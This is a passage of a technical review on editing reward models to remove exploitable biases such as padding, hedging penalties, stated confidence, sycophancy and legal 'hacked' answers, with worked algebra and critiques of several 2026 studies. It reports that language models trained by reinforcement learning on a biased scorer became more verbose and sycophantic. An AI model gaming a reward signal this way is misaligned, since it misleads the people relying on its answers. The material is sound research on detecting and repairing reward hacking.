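Take embeddings of three numbers, a head w = (2, 1, 0) with no constant, and a hacked-minus-clean difference d = (1, 0, 2). The gap is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 2. All of it comes from the first coordinate, because the head has no weight on the third. But d is longer along the third axis, so the fitted direction v = (0.45, 0, 0.89) has a cosine of only 0.45 with the axis that causes the gap. The edited head is

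w − (w·v)v = (2, 1, 0) − 0.4 × (1, 0, 2) = (1.6, 1, −0.8)

| | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Gap on the fitted examples, difference (1, 0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Gap for a held-out exploit, difference (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.6 |
| Score of a good answer at (3, 1, 0) | 7 | 5.8 |

The fitted gap closes, although the scorer still rewards the first coordinate at four-fifths of the old rate. The edited head gives the third coordinate, which had no effect before, a weight of −0.8. On the fitted examples, this produces a penalty of 1.6, which cancels the reward of 1.6 from the first coordinate. An exploit that moves only the first coordinate avoids the penalty and keeps 80 per cent of its advantage. The score of an innocent input at (0, 0, 5) falls from 0 to −4.

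Ablating the first axis itself would have closed both gaps, but it would also have cut the good answer's score from 7 to 1, because that answer earns most of its score on the same axis. Removing the axis that causes a gap can therefore also lower the scores of good answers.

An average difference like (1, 0, 2) can come largely from very few inputs. Suppose there are ten pairs, and the hacked embedding differs from the clean one by (1, 0, 0) in nine of them and by (1, 0, 20) in the tenth. The average is (1, 0, 2), so we remove the same direction as before. The average score gap is then zero, but the hacked input still scores 1.6 higher than the clean one in each of the nine pairs and 14.4 lower in the tenth.

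*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* warns that a few outliers can pull the mean in this way, and offers a version that uses the Tukey median, a central point in many dimensions that outliers hardly move. The median takes a lot of computation for long embeddings, so the paper generally recommends the mean. The other remedy is to report how often the hacked input scores higher, along with the average gap. As He and colleagues observe, a score with equal group averages can still be informative about which of two inputs ranks higher. Developers who use a reward model to pick the best of several answers depend on that ranking.

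### Unmatched groups

Matching the inputs also has an algebraic justification. Suppose that correctness moves an embedding by a vector c and padding moves it by p. If 80 per cent of the padded answers in the fitting data are correct but only 40 per cent of the short ones are, the difference of means is p + 0.4c. Ablation sets this combination to zero, so what remains of the two vectors, p′ and c′, satisfies p′ = −0.4c′. If the edited scorer still scores a correct answer 10 points above a wrong one, it must score a padded answer 4 points below an equally correct short one. This penalty is always 0.4 times the reward for correctness, so it is zero only if that reward is zero.

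He et al. prove a general form of this. Suppose two yes-or-no properties are correlated in the data. If an edit makes the average embedding the same for inputs with and without the first property, both overall and among inputs with the same value of the second, it also removes any linear signal for the second. In matched pairs, each padded answer is as correct as its short partner, so the fraction drops from 0.4 to 0 and the conflict disappears.

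### What held-out examples can add

Let w′ be the edited head, and let d_new be the average difference between hacked and clean embeddings in a new set of examples. The remaining score gap in the new set is w′·d_new, which equals w′·(d_new − d) because w′·d = 0. A held-out test therefore measures only how much the shift from the fitted difference d to d_new affects the edited head's score.

If the researcher splits one data set at random, the two averages approach each other as the number of examples grows, so with enough examples the held-out gap closes almost completely, whatever the mechanism. A random split guards against a direction made of noise, but passing it shows little more than that there were enough examples. In the worked example, fresh pairs of the same kind would have shown a gap near zero, and only the exploit with the difference (1, 0, 0) revealed the mistake. A split that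 holds out whole kinds of input is stricter and therefore more informative.

The agreement between directions fitted to separate halves of the data shows how much of the gap removal should close under a random split. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.82 between two such directions in a language model. If a linear scorer's head makes the same angle with both, then by the formula for the gap closed, removing the direction fitted to one half closes 82 per cent of the gap in the other. The remaining 18 per cent would then reflect noise in the estimate rather than a second mechanism.

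### Why random directions are a weak control

In D dimensions, a random direction u typically has a cosine of about 1/√D, positive or negative, with any fixed vector. For D = 4,096 that is 1/64. Ablating u changes the gap by (w·u)(u·d), and each factor is about 1/64 of the length of the vector concerned, so the change is about 1/4,096 of |w||d|. If the cosine between w and d is 0.24, the gap is 0.24|w||d|, and the change amounts to

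1 ÷ (4,096 × 0.24) ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1 per cent of the gap, in either direction. The value 0.24 is realistic, since it is the average cosine that Liu and colleagues measured between the heads of eight reward models and their exploit directions.

A study can thus report that its fitted direction closed 100 per cent of the gap and random directions closed 0.1 per cent, but both figures follow from the algebra if the first was measured on the fitting examples. On held-out examples, beating random directions shows that v overlaps with both w and d by more than chance. Almost any direction computed from the same data would also beat them.

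For a linear scorer, removing a random direction could not have matched the effect of removing the fitted one, because the two directions barely overlap. Researchers often treat this lack of overlap as a merit. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) calls its random directions a suitable control because their cosines with the fitted direction were within about 0.02 of zero. The comparison is more informative in a language model, which has many nonlinear layers, because even a small random edit might have disrupted later computation. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, ablating a random direction at every layer changed the wording of 42 out of 50 responses in one half of the data and 44 out of 50 in the other. The behaviour under study still occurred in 19 and 23 responses, compared with 21 and 23 without any edit. Ablating the fitted direction reduced those counts to 9 and 5.

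The effect of removing random directions grows slowly with the number removed. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the earlier experiments on BERT, a word-predicting model with 768-dimensional embeddings. Projecting out 41 random directions lowered its accuracy from 94.12 to 93.98 per cent, while projecting out 41 directions built from the average embeddings of words in different grammatical roles lowered it to 79.49 per cent.

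A more demanding control uses directions that overlap more with the vectors that matter. *What Would Falsify It?*, for example, uses random directions that follow the spread of the model's internal states. With a linear head, the typical overlap between such a direction and w is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the overall spread of the embeddings. This is larger than the overlap for a uniformly random direction whenever embeddings vary more along w than along an average direction.

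Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, show that the choice of control can reverse a verdict. They wanted to stop language models from revealing memorised personal data, and chose directions to edit from a learned dictionary, a large set of directions that a separate network had extracted from the model's internal states. In one model, the direction they selected for names suppressed the names far more than directions drawn uniformly at random did. But when they made edits of the same size along 20 other directions drawn at random from the dictionary, 14 worked better than the selected one. In another layer of that model, none of the 20 came close, so a direction can pass this stricter control.

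Controls can also overlap too much with the real direction, as the shuffled-label directions showed. *SteerCheck* measured the effect of this overlap by adding directions to a language model's internal states, at strengths that disrupted unrelated text equally. It compared the real direction with three families of 320 controls: evenly random directions, random mixtures of the eight directions along which the internal states vary most, and directions made by randomly flipping the signs of paired differences. No control in the first two families had as large an effect as the real direction. Their cosines with it had a standard deviation of 0.014 for the evenly random directions and 0.34 for the mixtures. Four of the sign-flipped directions had a larger effect, and all four had cosines above 0.80 with the real direction. Within that family, the effect tended to increase with the cosine (rank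 correlation 0.94). A linear scorer would behave similarly, because adding an amount a of a direction u changes its score by a(w·u).

### Estimating the direction from fooled pairs

For a difference-of-means direction, w·v is the score gap divided by |d|. The cosine between the head and the direction is therefore the score gap rescaled, so reporting a positive cosine alongside the gap adds no evidence.

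The researcher can also make w·v positive by keeping only the fooled pairs, in which the hacked input outscored its clean partner. In each of these pairs, w·(hacked embedding − clean embedding) is positive. The direction v is the sum of these differences scaled to unit length, so w·v is positive too. This holds for any linear scorer with at least one fooled pair, even one that does not favour the exploit overall.

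The choice of pairs can decide the result of the ablation. Suppose w = (1, 0) and two pairs have differences (1, 0) and (−1, 2). The hacked input scores 1 point higher in the first pair and 1 point lower in the second, so the average gap is zero. The direction computed from both pairs is (0, 1), which is orthogonal to w, so ablating it changes no score. The direction computed from only the first pair, where the scorer was fooled, is w itself, and ablating it gives every input the same score.

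Liu and colleagues found that the cosine between head and direction averaged 0.24 when they used only fooled pairs and −0.05 when they used all pairs. They take the increase as a sign that fooled pairs better isolate what the reward model rewards. That may be so, but selecting fooled pairs would raise the cosine even without an exploit. Suppose the paired differences are pure noise, spread evenly over 100 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and ten pairs happen to fool the scorer. Along w, the selected differences average about 0.8, because selection keeps only positive values. In the other 99 dimensions, their average is a vector of length about √(99 ÷ 10) ≈ 3.1. The cosine with w is then about 0.25. If the noise filled 4,096 dimensions evenly, the cosine would be only 0.04. The noise in real embeddings fills fewer dimensions than the embedding has, because the coordinates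 are correlated, but how many varies from model to model.

Selecting fooled pairs makes sense when the aim is to repair the scorer, since those are its errors. But the selection also makes w·v positive, so ablation must narrow the gap on any new set of pairs whose average difference has a positive component along v. Finding out whether the scorer favours the exploit in general requires measuring the gap on all pairs, including those where the clean input scored higher.

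### Scores computed by cosine similarity

Some scorers compare the embedding with a query vector q, for example the embedding of a caption, and use the cosine of the angle between them:

score = (h·q) ÷ (|h||q|)

The numerator of a cosine score is linear in h but the denominator is not, so the results above do not hold. For the embedding (3, 4) and the query (0, 1), the score is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. Removing the first axis, on which the query is zero, changes the embedding to (0, 4). This points along the query, so the score rises to 1. With a linear head, removing an axis that has zero weight leaves the score unchanged.

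In general, if v is at right angles to the query, ablation divides the score by √(1 − cos²(v, h)). In the example cos(v, h) = 0.6, so the divisor is 0.8. Ablation moves the score away from zero for every input that has a component along v, and by a larger factor when |cos(v, h)| is larger. A change in a cosine score after ablation is therefore no evidence that the match between embedding and query runs along v, because the component along v may have lowered the score only by making the embedding longer. Computing v·q distinguishes the two cases, since v·q is zero when that component affects only the length.

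The guarantee about the mean gap fails too. Let the clean embeddings be (1, 1) and (−1, 1), both hacked embeddings be (0, 1), and the query be (0, 1) again. Both groups average (0, 1), so the difference of means is zero and there is no direction to remove. But the clean inputs score 0.71 and the hacked ones 1.

To recover the linear case, the researcher can scale every embedding to length 1, fit and ablate the direction, and then take the dot product with the query without rescaling. In the first example, (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.8), and the score stays at 0.8. This tests something slightly different from the actual scorer, because it still divides by the embedding's original length. Rescaling after the ablation shows what the actual scorer would do with the edited embedding. A paper should state which method it used. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) also describes scorers that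 divide only by the query's length, so the embedding's length still affects the score. These are linear in h, and all the earlier results apply to them.

A handful of coordinates can also dominate cosine scores. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) removed the one, three or five coordinates that contributed most to the cosine similarity between word embeddings in several language models, and found that the similarity was extremely sensitive to these "rogue" dimensions. Ablating a direction that includes one of them could therefore change many cosine scores for reasons unrelated to the exploit.

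### What LEACE guarantees and what it leaves open

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is a refinement of mean projection. After the edit, no linear classifier can recover the property from the embedding, in the sense that no predictor of the form w·h plus a constant has a lower average loss than a predictor that ignores the input, for any convex loss function (the usual kind in training classifiers). *LEACE* proves that this holds if and only if the groups have equal average embeddings. Equal averages are sufficient because, with a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss over a group is at least its loss at the group's average embedding. If all groups share one average, always giving the prediction at that average, which is a constant, does at least as well as the original predictor.

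Ordinary ablation of the difference of means meets the same condition, so it carries the same guarantee. LEACE differs in changing the embeddings as little as possible. For two groups its edit is

h − (u·(h − m))d, where u = Σ⁻¹d ÷ (d·Σ⁻¹d)

Here m is the average of all embeddings and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. LEACE still moves the embedding along d, but it uses a different vector, u, to calculate how far, whereas ordinary ablation uses d for both. In the example of correlated coordinates, where d = (1, 0), u is (1, −0.5). LEACE replaces the first coordinate with the best linear guess of it from the second, while ordinary ablation sets it to zero and also loses the part that the second coordinate predicts. *MidSteer* (2026) derives the standard removal formula as a special case of LEACE. Apart from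 the recentring on m, the two formulas are the same when all coordinates have equal variance and are uncorrelated.

For a linear scorer, the LEACE edit is also equivalent to replacing the head w with w − (w·d)u, and it also closes the fitted gap completely. LEACE can damage other scores less than ablation does, but because the fitted gap is guaranteed to close, its closing is not evidence that the hacked score depends on the direction. That guarantee covers only the data used to compute d and Σ, and on new inputs it holds approximately at best.

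The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear scorers, because two groups can have the same average but different distributions. Suppose some coordinate is 0 for every clean input, and the exploit moves it to 3 in half of the hacked inputs and to −3 in the rest. The averages are equal, so a linear head gives both groups the same mean score. But many networks contain ReLU units, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If one unit takes the coordinate and another takes its negative, their outputs add up to 3 for every hacked input and 0 for every clean one, so the group means differ again in the next layer.

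*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports this in DINOv2, a vision model, where the property was the background of the image. Classifiers were scored by the chance that they rank a random image with the property above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. After LEACE at layer 9, a newly trained linear classifier reached 0.59, but a nonlinear one stayed above 0.98. The group averages matched, but the covariances still differed. Linear classifiers recovered within two more layers. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, a nonlinear classifier still identified gender with 81.6 per cent accuracy after the single projection.

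It is hard to hide a property from nonlinear classifiers as well as linear ones. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can hide a property from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the embedding, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that earlier attempts trained the eraser against a nonlinear opponent, and that this training could be unstable and often left the erasure incomplete.

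If the scorer has nonlinear layers after the edit, the fitted gap may stay open, so if it closes, that is a finding about the scorer. A gap that stays open is harder to interpret, because the score may not depend on the exploit's average shift at all, or it may depend on both that shift and differences in distribution shape that the projection doesn't remove.

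## Experiments on reward models with known biases and constructed exploits

Removing the difference-of-means direction always closes a linear scorer's average gap on the fitted examples, so closing that gap cannot distinguish one bias from another. Experiments on real reward models are more informative when they test new kinds of answers, check how individual pairs rank, or measure what else the scorer loses. Four studies from 2026 did some of this for biases that researchers could name in advance and, in most cases, insert into the answers.

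Fein and colleagues tested the older DeBERTa reward model and four recent reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and near-leading scores on RewardBench 2. Three of the recent models came from the developer Skywork, which trained them by the same procedure on different base models. The fourth came from the research institute AllenAI.

### Padding

DeBERTa favoured padded answers, but the newer models had the opposite bias. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and the correction seems to have gone too far.

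| Reward model | Short correct answer beats wrong one, before and after removal (%) | Padded correct answer beats wrong one, before and after removal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| AllenAI, 8 billion parameters | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8 billion | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6 billion | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |

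The same procedure reduced a bonus for padding in one model and a penalty for it in the others, because v always points from short answers to padded ones, while w·v is positive in a model that rewards padding and negative in one that penalises it. In the newer models, padded answers still did 3 to 6 points worse than short ones after the edit, and the improvement in Skywork-Llama was not statistically significant. Most of DeBERTa's apparent skill with padded answers had been a preference for length. Editing it almost closed the gap between short and padded answers, but the edited model ranked right answers above wrong ones less than half the time, whether they were short or padded.

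These answers were all solutions to school maths problems. To test whether the direction applied beyond maths, Fein and colleagues made the same edit on the varied questions in RewardBench 2 and measured the Spearman rank correlation between reward and answer length. In DeBERTa it fell from 0.611 to 0.067. Although the direction was fitted to padded arithmetic, the edit removed nearly all of the model's preference for length on other subjects. This is much stronger evidence than closing the gap on more arithmetic would have been.

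In AllenAI's model, the same edit raised the correlation from 0.369 to 0.441, and the Skywork models showed smaller rises. Fein and colleagues interpret these rises as the intended correction, because the edit restored some reward to long answers that the scorers had marked down. But the scorers already gave longer answers higher scores on this benchmark. It seems that a scorer can penalise padded arithmetic and still give longer answers higher scores in general, and that the fitted direction captures only the penalty. Longer answers may also deserve some of their higher scores.

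Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent after the length edit. Removing the length, position, hedging and stated-confidence directions together also gave 69.3 per cent. The statistical test behind the claim of no serious harm allowed for a loss of up to 5 points, so it could not rule out a smaller one, and AllenAI's model did lose 1.9 points. The length edit worked best on DeBERTa, but that model is weak evidence about harm because it had almost no ability on this benchmark to lose. Its accuracy was only 26.4 per cent before the edit, and its average reward was just 0.005 higher for the better answers than for the worse ones.

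### Picking the best of 64 answers

A length bias causes practical problems when a developer uses a reward model to choose among many answers to the same question. Fein and colleagues had a small language model write 64 answers to each maths question, fitted the length direction on 512 questions and tested the effect of removing it on 807 others. The average absolute correlation between reward and length within a question fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of questions whose top-scoring answer was correct rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent.

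All of that gain came from DeBERTa, whose accuracy rose from 32.8 to 36.4 per cent. The accuracy of the other four models changed by at most 0.2 points. Their rewards had barely depended on length within a question, with correlations between −0.024 and 0.030, so there was little bias to remove.

For open-ended requests from the AlpacaEval benchmark, Fein and colleagues fitted new directions, because a direction's usefulness depends on the data that produced it. They contrasted the two longest and two shortest of the 64 answers to each of 293 prompts. They did not match these answers for quality, so the directions may also capture some quality differences. On 512 new prompts, removing the directions reduced the average within-prompt correlation between answer length and score from 0.10 to 0.04. A judge then compared the answers chosen by the edited and original scorers, with a statistical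 adjustment for length. The edited scorer won between 51.5 and 54.4 per cent of comparisons for four of the models, but only 46.2 per cent for AllenAI's.

An older method, which estimates how reward depends on length across all prompts and subtracts that part, did worse here. It cut the average correlation pooled across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037, but slightly raised the average within-prompt correlation, to 0.116. Choosing the best of 64 answers depends on the ranking within a prompt, so the pooled figure was misleading.

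### Hedging, stated confidence and answer position

A good reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. All five models penalised hedging whether or not the answer was right. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered the rate at which they beat wrong ones by 9.4 points in DeBERTa and by 22.6 to 30.6 points in the newer models. After Fein and colleagues removed the hedging direction, this penalty ranged from −3.6 to 1.8 points.

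They also split the questions by whether the scorer ranked the right answer first when no answer was hedged. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Skywork-Llama ranked the plain version of a correct answer above the hedged one almost every time in both groups before the edit. After the edit, it did so 65.4 per cent of the time on questions it got right and 33.7 per cent on questions it got wrong. The uniform penalty on hedging had hidden a sensible preference for hedged answers where the scorer was unreliable. The algebra does not guarantee this result, which concerns which pairs changed and not just the average gap. There were exceptions, such as the maths questions that the larger Skywork-Qwen model got wrong, where it still ranked the plain version higher 60.8 per cent of the time.

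The hedging direction also had some effect on RewardBench 2, where nobody had inserted the hedging phrase. In the 257 cases where the edit changed which answer scored highest, GPT-5.1 rated the newly favoured answers' uncertainty at 3.29 out of 10 on average, against 2.40 for the answers they replaced.

The edit cut one Skywork model's average margin between better and worse answers on RewardBench 2 from 20.22 to 5.23 points, although accuracy barely changed in any Skywork model. The direction accounted for about three-quarters of that margin but was not needed to rank the answers. A developer training a language model on the edited reward model would have to rescale the rewards, or the penalty for drifting from the reference model would have much more weight relative to the reward.

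Stated confidence was harder to handle. Fein and colleagues attached "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer and recorded which label the scorer rewarded most. They correlated that label with whether the scorer could identify the right answer. A well-calibrated scorer would favour high confidence mainly on questions it gets right, so the correlation would be high. They fitted a direction to each label and removed all three at several strengths α.

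| Reward model | Original correlation | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen, 8 billion | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6 billion | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI, 8 billion | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal more than doubled the correlation in the larger Skywork-Qwen model, but cut it by more than half in the two models that were best calibrated to begin with. In those two, the directions apparently contained useful information about correctness as well as an unearned preference for confident labels. At α = 1.5, which leaves the component at half its original size with the opposite sign, the correlation was close to zero almost everywhere. The best strength therefore differs between models, and a developer would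 need separate data to choose it.

Position bias means that a scorer's accuracy depends on where the right answer appears in a list of options. For multiple-choice questions, Fein and colleagues removed a set of directions that represent positions A to D. On maths questions, this cut the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions from 27.7 to 4.3 points. Skywork-Llama's standard deviation went from 7.6 to 7.7, and the other models improved modestly or not at all.

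### Agreement with the user

For sycophancy, the user's message included a suggested answer, and the direction separated answers that agreed with the suggestion from answers that did not. A wrong suggestion should not mislead a scorer that can identify the right answer without help, but a correct suggestion may reasonably change the ranking of a scorer that can't.

Removing the direction often made the models less likely to accept correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. On BigBench, a collection of varied tasks, the larger Skywork-Qwen model's acceptance of wrong suggestions fell from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent on questions it could otherwise answer. On questions it got wrong alone, the rate at which correct suggestions helped fell from 57.0 to 16.8 per cent. AllenAI's model did worse on maths questions, where its acceptance of wrong suggestions rose from 75.6 to 88.7 per cent after the edit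 and its acceptance of helpful ones fell from 96.3 to 27.6 per cent.

A linear edit lowers an answer's score by (w·v)(v·h). If agreement with a wrong suggestion and agreement with a right one have the same coordinate along v, both lose the same amount at any removal strength. Fein and colleagues trained classifiers to tell these two kinds of agreement apart, and the classifiers scored between 0.491 and 0.771, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The embeddings evidently contain a good deal of information about whether an answer agrees with the user, but much less about whether it should agree.

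### A direction for each kind of hack

Liu and colleagues built RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 matched pairs of answers, around faults that are harder to notice than extra length or hesitancy. For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and correct answers, and a language model rewrote each answer to introduce one fault, such as an invented court case, a missing element of a legal test, or a firm conclusion where caution was warranted. The two answers had nearly the same number of words, with an average ratio of 1.01. The other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark of general questions.

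Eight reward models ranked the right answer above the hacked one in 67.5 to 84.1 per cent of the 967 test pairs, but accuracy was much lower on some kinds of pairs. For example, GRM, a 3-billion-parameter model, chose the right answer in only 21.4 per cent of the pairs where the hacked answer had lost its cautious wording.

Liu and colleagues developed HARVE to repair these errors by removing several directions from the reward head at once. For each reward model, they selected the three or four legal fault types that fooled it most often and fitted one direction to each, using only the pairs that had fooled the model. They had 18 to 20 fitting pairs per fault type, and 3 to 20 of these, about 9 on average, had fooled the model. A mean of so few vectors, each with up to 6,144 numbers, will contain much that is specific to individual answers.

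They chose the removal strength α separately for each model, with values from 1.10 to 2.50. Because these all exceed 1, the edited heads penalise the directions that the original heads rewarded. At α = 2.5, the weight along each removed direction becomes −1.5 times its original value. This may be a good repair, but it is weaker evidence about what the original score depended on than exact removal (α = 1), because a penalty can lower a hacked answer's score by more than the direction had added to it.

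Liu and colleagues report that the edited models chose the right answer 21.1 points more often on average in the targeted categories, though their figures for the eight individual models imply an average gain of about 24 points. All eight improved, by 15 to 36 points. Two versions of fine-tuning gained much less, but they were at a disadvantage because they used at most 942 training pairs and did not update the reward head, the part that HARVE changes.

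Their text also says that all eight models improved on the categories they had not targeted. Their results show five improvements and three small falls:

| Reward model | Right answer chosen in untargeted categories, before and after (%) |
|---|---|
| GRM, 3 billion parameters | 84.81 → 84.38 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 91.17 → 89.58 |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 82.78 → 80.90 |

The drops are small compared with the gains, but the last two models also lost more than 4 points on general questions where a polished answer hides an error. Repairing the legal categories apparently worsened performance elsewhere.

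Liu and colleagues tested on unrelated data with RM-Bench, which covers chat, code, maths and safety. Their individual results for the eight models give an average gain of 5.3 points, although they report 2.4 in their summary. One model, RM-Mistral, gained 20.65 points, about half of the total. They also considered RM-Bench performance when choosing α, so the benchmark was not fully held out. They did not train a language model on an edited scorer, so we don't know whether a model trained on one would learn to exploit it in a new way.

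### Whether the hacking directions interact

To examine what the fitted directions contained, Liu and colleagues built a style direction from the difference between the longest and shortest quarters of correct answers in the untargeted categories. Its cosine with the hacking directions averaged 0.40. They then split each hacking direction into a part along the style direction and a part orthogonal to it, and removed each part separately.

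| Removed from the head | Average change in how often the right answer won, targeted categories (points) |
|---|---|
| Style direction only | −0.8 |
| Remainder only | +5.3 |
| Full hacking direction | +16.7 |

The full direction achieved far more than the sum of what its two parts achieved separately, and Liu and colleagues conclude that reward hacking arises from directions that interact. But the scores in this experiment come from a linear head, which adds up the contributions of different coordinates without any interaction between them. The pattern has two simpler explanations.

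Projection produces cross terms. Suppose the style direction is (1, 0, 0), the remainder points along (0, 1, 0), and the full hacking direction is v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Let the head be w = (2, 1, 1) and the average difference between hacked and correct answers be d = (0, 5, 10), so the score gap is w · d = 15.

| Direction removed | Calculation | Fall in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Style, (1, 0, 0) | 2 × 0 | 0 |
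| Remainder, (0, 1, 0) | 1 × 5 | 5 |
| Full direction, (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2 × 4 | 8 |

The hacked answers have no more style than the correct ones, so removing the style direction does not change the score gap. But they extend 4 units further along v, and removing v subtracts 0.6 units of style for each unit along it. The hacked answers therefore lose 2.4 units of style relative to the correct ones, and because the head rewards style at 2 points per unit, the gap falls by 4.8 points. The change in the second coordinate lowers it by another 3.2. The total drop of 8 points is larger than the combined drop from removing the style direction and the second coordinate separately, even though the scorer has no interactions.

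The other explanation is that Liu and colleagues measured how often the right answer won, which can hide partial reductions in a hacked answer's lead. Suppose a hacked answer leads the right one by 10 points, and removing either part of the direction cuts the lead by 6. Removing both parts cuts it by 12, so the effects on the score add up exactly, but the right answer wins only when both parts are removed.

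Interactions may still exist in the earlier layers that produce the embedding, but editing the head cannot reveal them. The average for the style direction also hides large differences between models: removing it made one model 15.4 points worse and another 8.6 points better. The experiment does show that the hacking directions contained more than style, since removing style alone rarely helped much.

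### Choosing an edit for each data set

HARVE needs examples of the faults it is meant to remove. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), written by several of the same researchers, returned to this limitation three months later. It prepares edits in advance for seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. It then uses the scores on a new data set to choose which edits to apply, without labels for which answers were better.

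They first trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an embedding through a limited number of active coordinates. They reserved one coordinate for each attribute and trained it on measurable differences in text, such as word counts, and, for most attributes, on controlled rewrites of the same answer. They used the covariance between the embeddings and an attribute's coordinate as that attribute's direction, which is the direction embeddings move on average as the attribute increases. They then chose the removal strength that changed scores the most while lowering accuracy on ordinary preference data by no more than 2 percentage points.

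On a new data set, they ranked the attributes by how strongly the reward varied with each and by how much each edit changed the scores. One version of the method used the top edit and another combined up to four. Averaged over five reward models, the percentage of pairs ranked correctly was:

| Benchmark | Original | Fine-tuning baseline | One edit | Up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
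| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

A single edit produced most of the gain on every benchmark, and allowing six edits instead of four changed the results by less than a point. Liu and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict from pairs in which people preferred the answer that was shorter and no more heavily formatted, so a scorer that always chose the shorter answer would get every pair right. The jump on this benchmark shows that the edits weakened a preference for length and formatting, but it does not show better judgement, because the benchmark lacks pairs where people preferred the longer answer. The limit on lost accuracy gives some protection against overcorrection.

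A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the embedding using its own vector for each coordinate. When Liu and colleagues removed that vector instead of the covariance direction, the average gains on the three benchmarks fell from 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. The covariance direction includes whatever tends to accompany an attribute in real answers, such as the headings and lists that come with greater length. That probably explains much of its advantage, but it also means the attribute's name only loosely describes what the edit removes. In one reward model, for example, the sycophancy edit ranked first on RM-Bench, a benchmark mainly about style.

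The same sycophancy edit, applied everywhere, changed accuracy on RM-Bench by −0.7 to +11.0 points, depending on the reward model. This does not contradict the failure that Fein and colleagues found, because these benchmarks did not measure whether the edited models still rewarded agreement with a correct user.

Liu and colleagues also trained language models on an edited scorer, which neither of the two earlier studies had done. They ran reinforcement learning on two small models with either the original or the edited RM-Mistral scorer. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged the models' answers to 100 new prompts.

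| Language model | Scorer used in training | Quality (1 to 10) | Needlessly verbose | Sycophantic | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

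Training on the original scorer made both models wordier, and training on the edited one largely or entirely prevented this without lowering the quality rating. The evidence on verbosity is reasonably strong, but the evidence on sycophancy rests on differences of 4 and 8 answers out of 100. Training also lasted only 80 rounds, and a longer run would have been more likely to expose other weaknesses.

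### Fixing neurons across all layers

These edits all act on the final embedding or the head. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (April 2026), Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida instead changed individual neurons throughout the network, using a method they called CIRM. For each of five surface features (length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the question, exclamation marks and bold text), they found the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with the feature, positively or negatively, over 500 examples. When the model scored an answer, they set those neurons to their median values, so the neurons had the same values for a long answer as for a short one.

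The reasoning comes from causal mediation, which splits an effect into the part that passes through a chosen intermediate variable and the part that does not. If length affects reward only through the selected neurons, holding them constant leaves only the effect of the content. This result is not mathematically guaranteed, and a null result is possible, because later layers can respond to the change or recover the feature from other neurons.

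In FsfairX, one of the two reward models, Shinoda and colleagues held 1,900 neurons constant (0.085 per cent of the total). Accuracy on pairs where the better answer was shorter barely changed, from 77.93 to 78.02 per cent. A simple length penalty raised it to 85.12 per cent but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on pairs where the better answer was longer. In the other model, a 2-billion-parameter version of GRM, they held 21,500 neurons constant (1.7 per cent), and accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose from 45.68 to 47.59 per cent.

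They then used the scorers to label pairs of answers and trained language models on the labels. The trained Llama model's length-adjusted win rate against a reference model rose from 37.5 to 41.9 per cent with GRM and from 37.8 to 39.5 per cent with FsfairX. The share of preferred answers that were the longer of the pair fell from 54.85 to 51.71 per cent with GRM but barely changed with FsfairX, from 63.19 to 63.35 per cent, so a reduced length bias cannot explain the FsfairX improvement.

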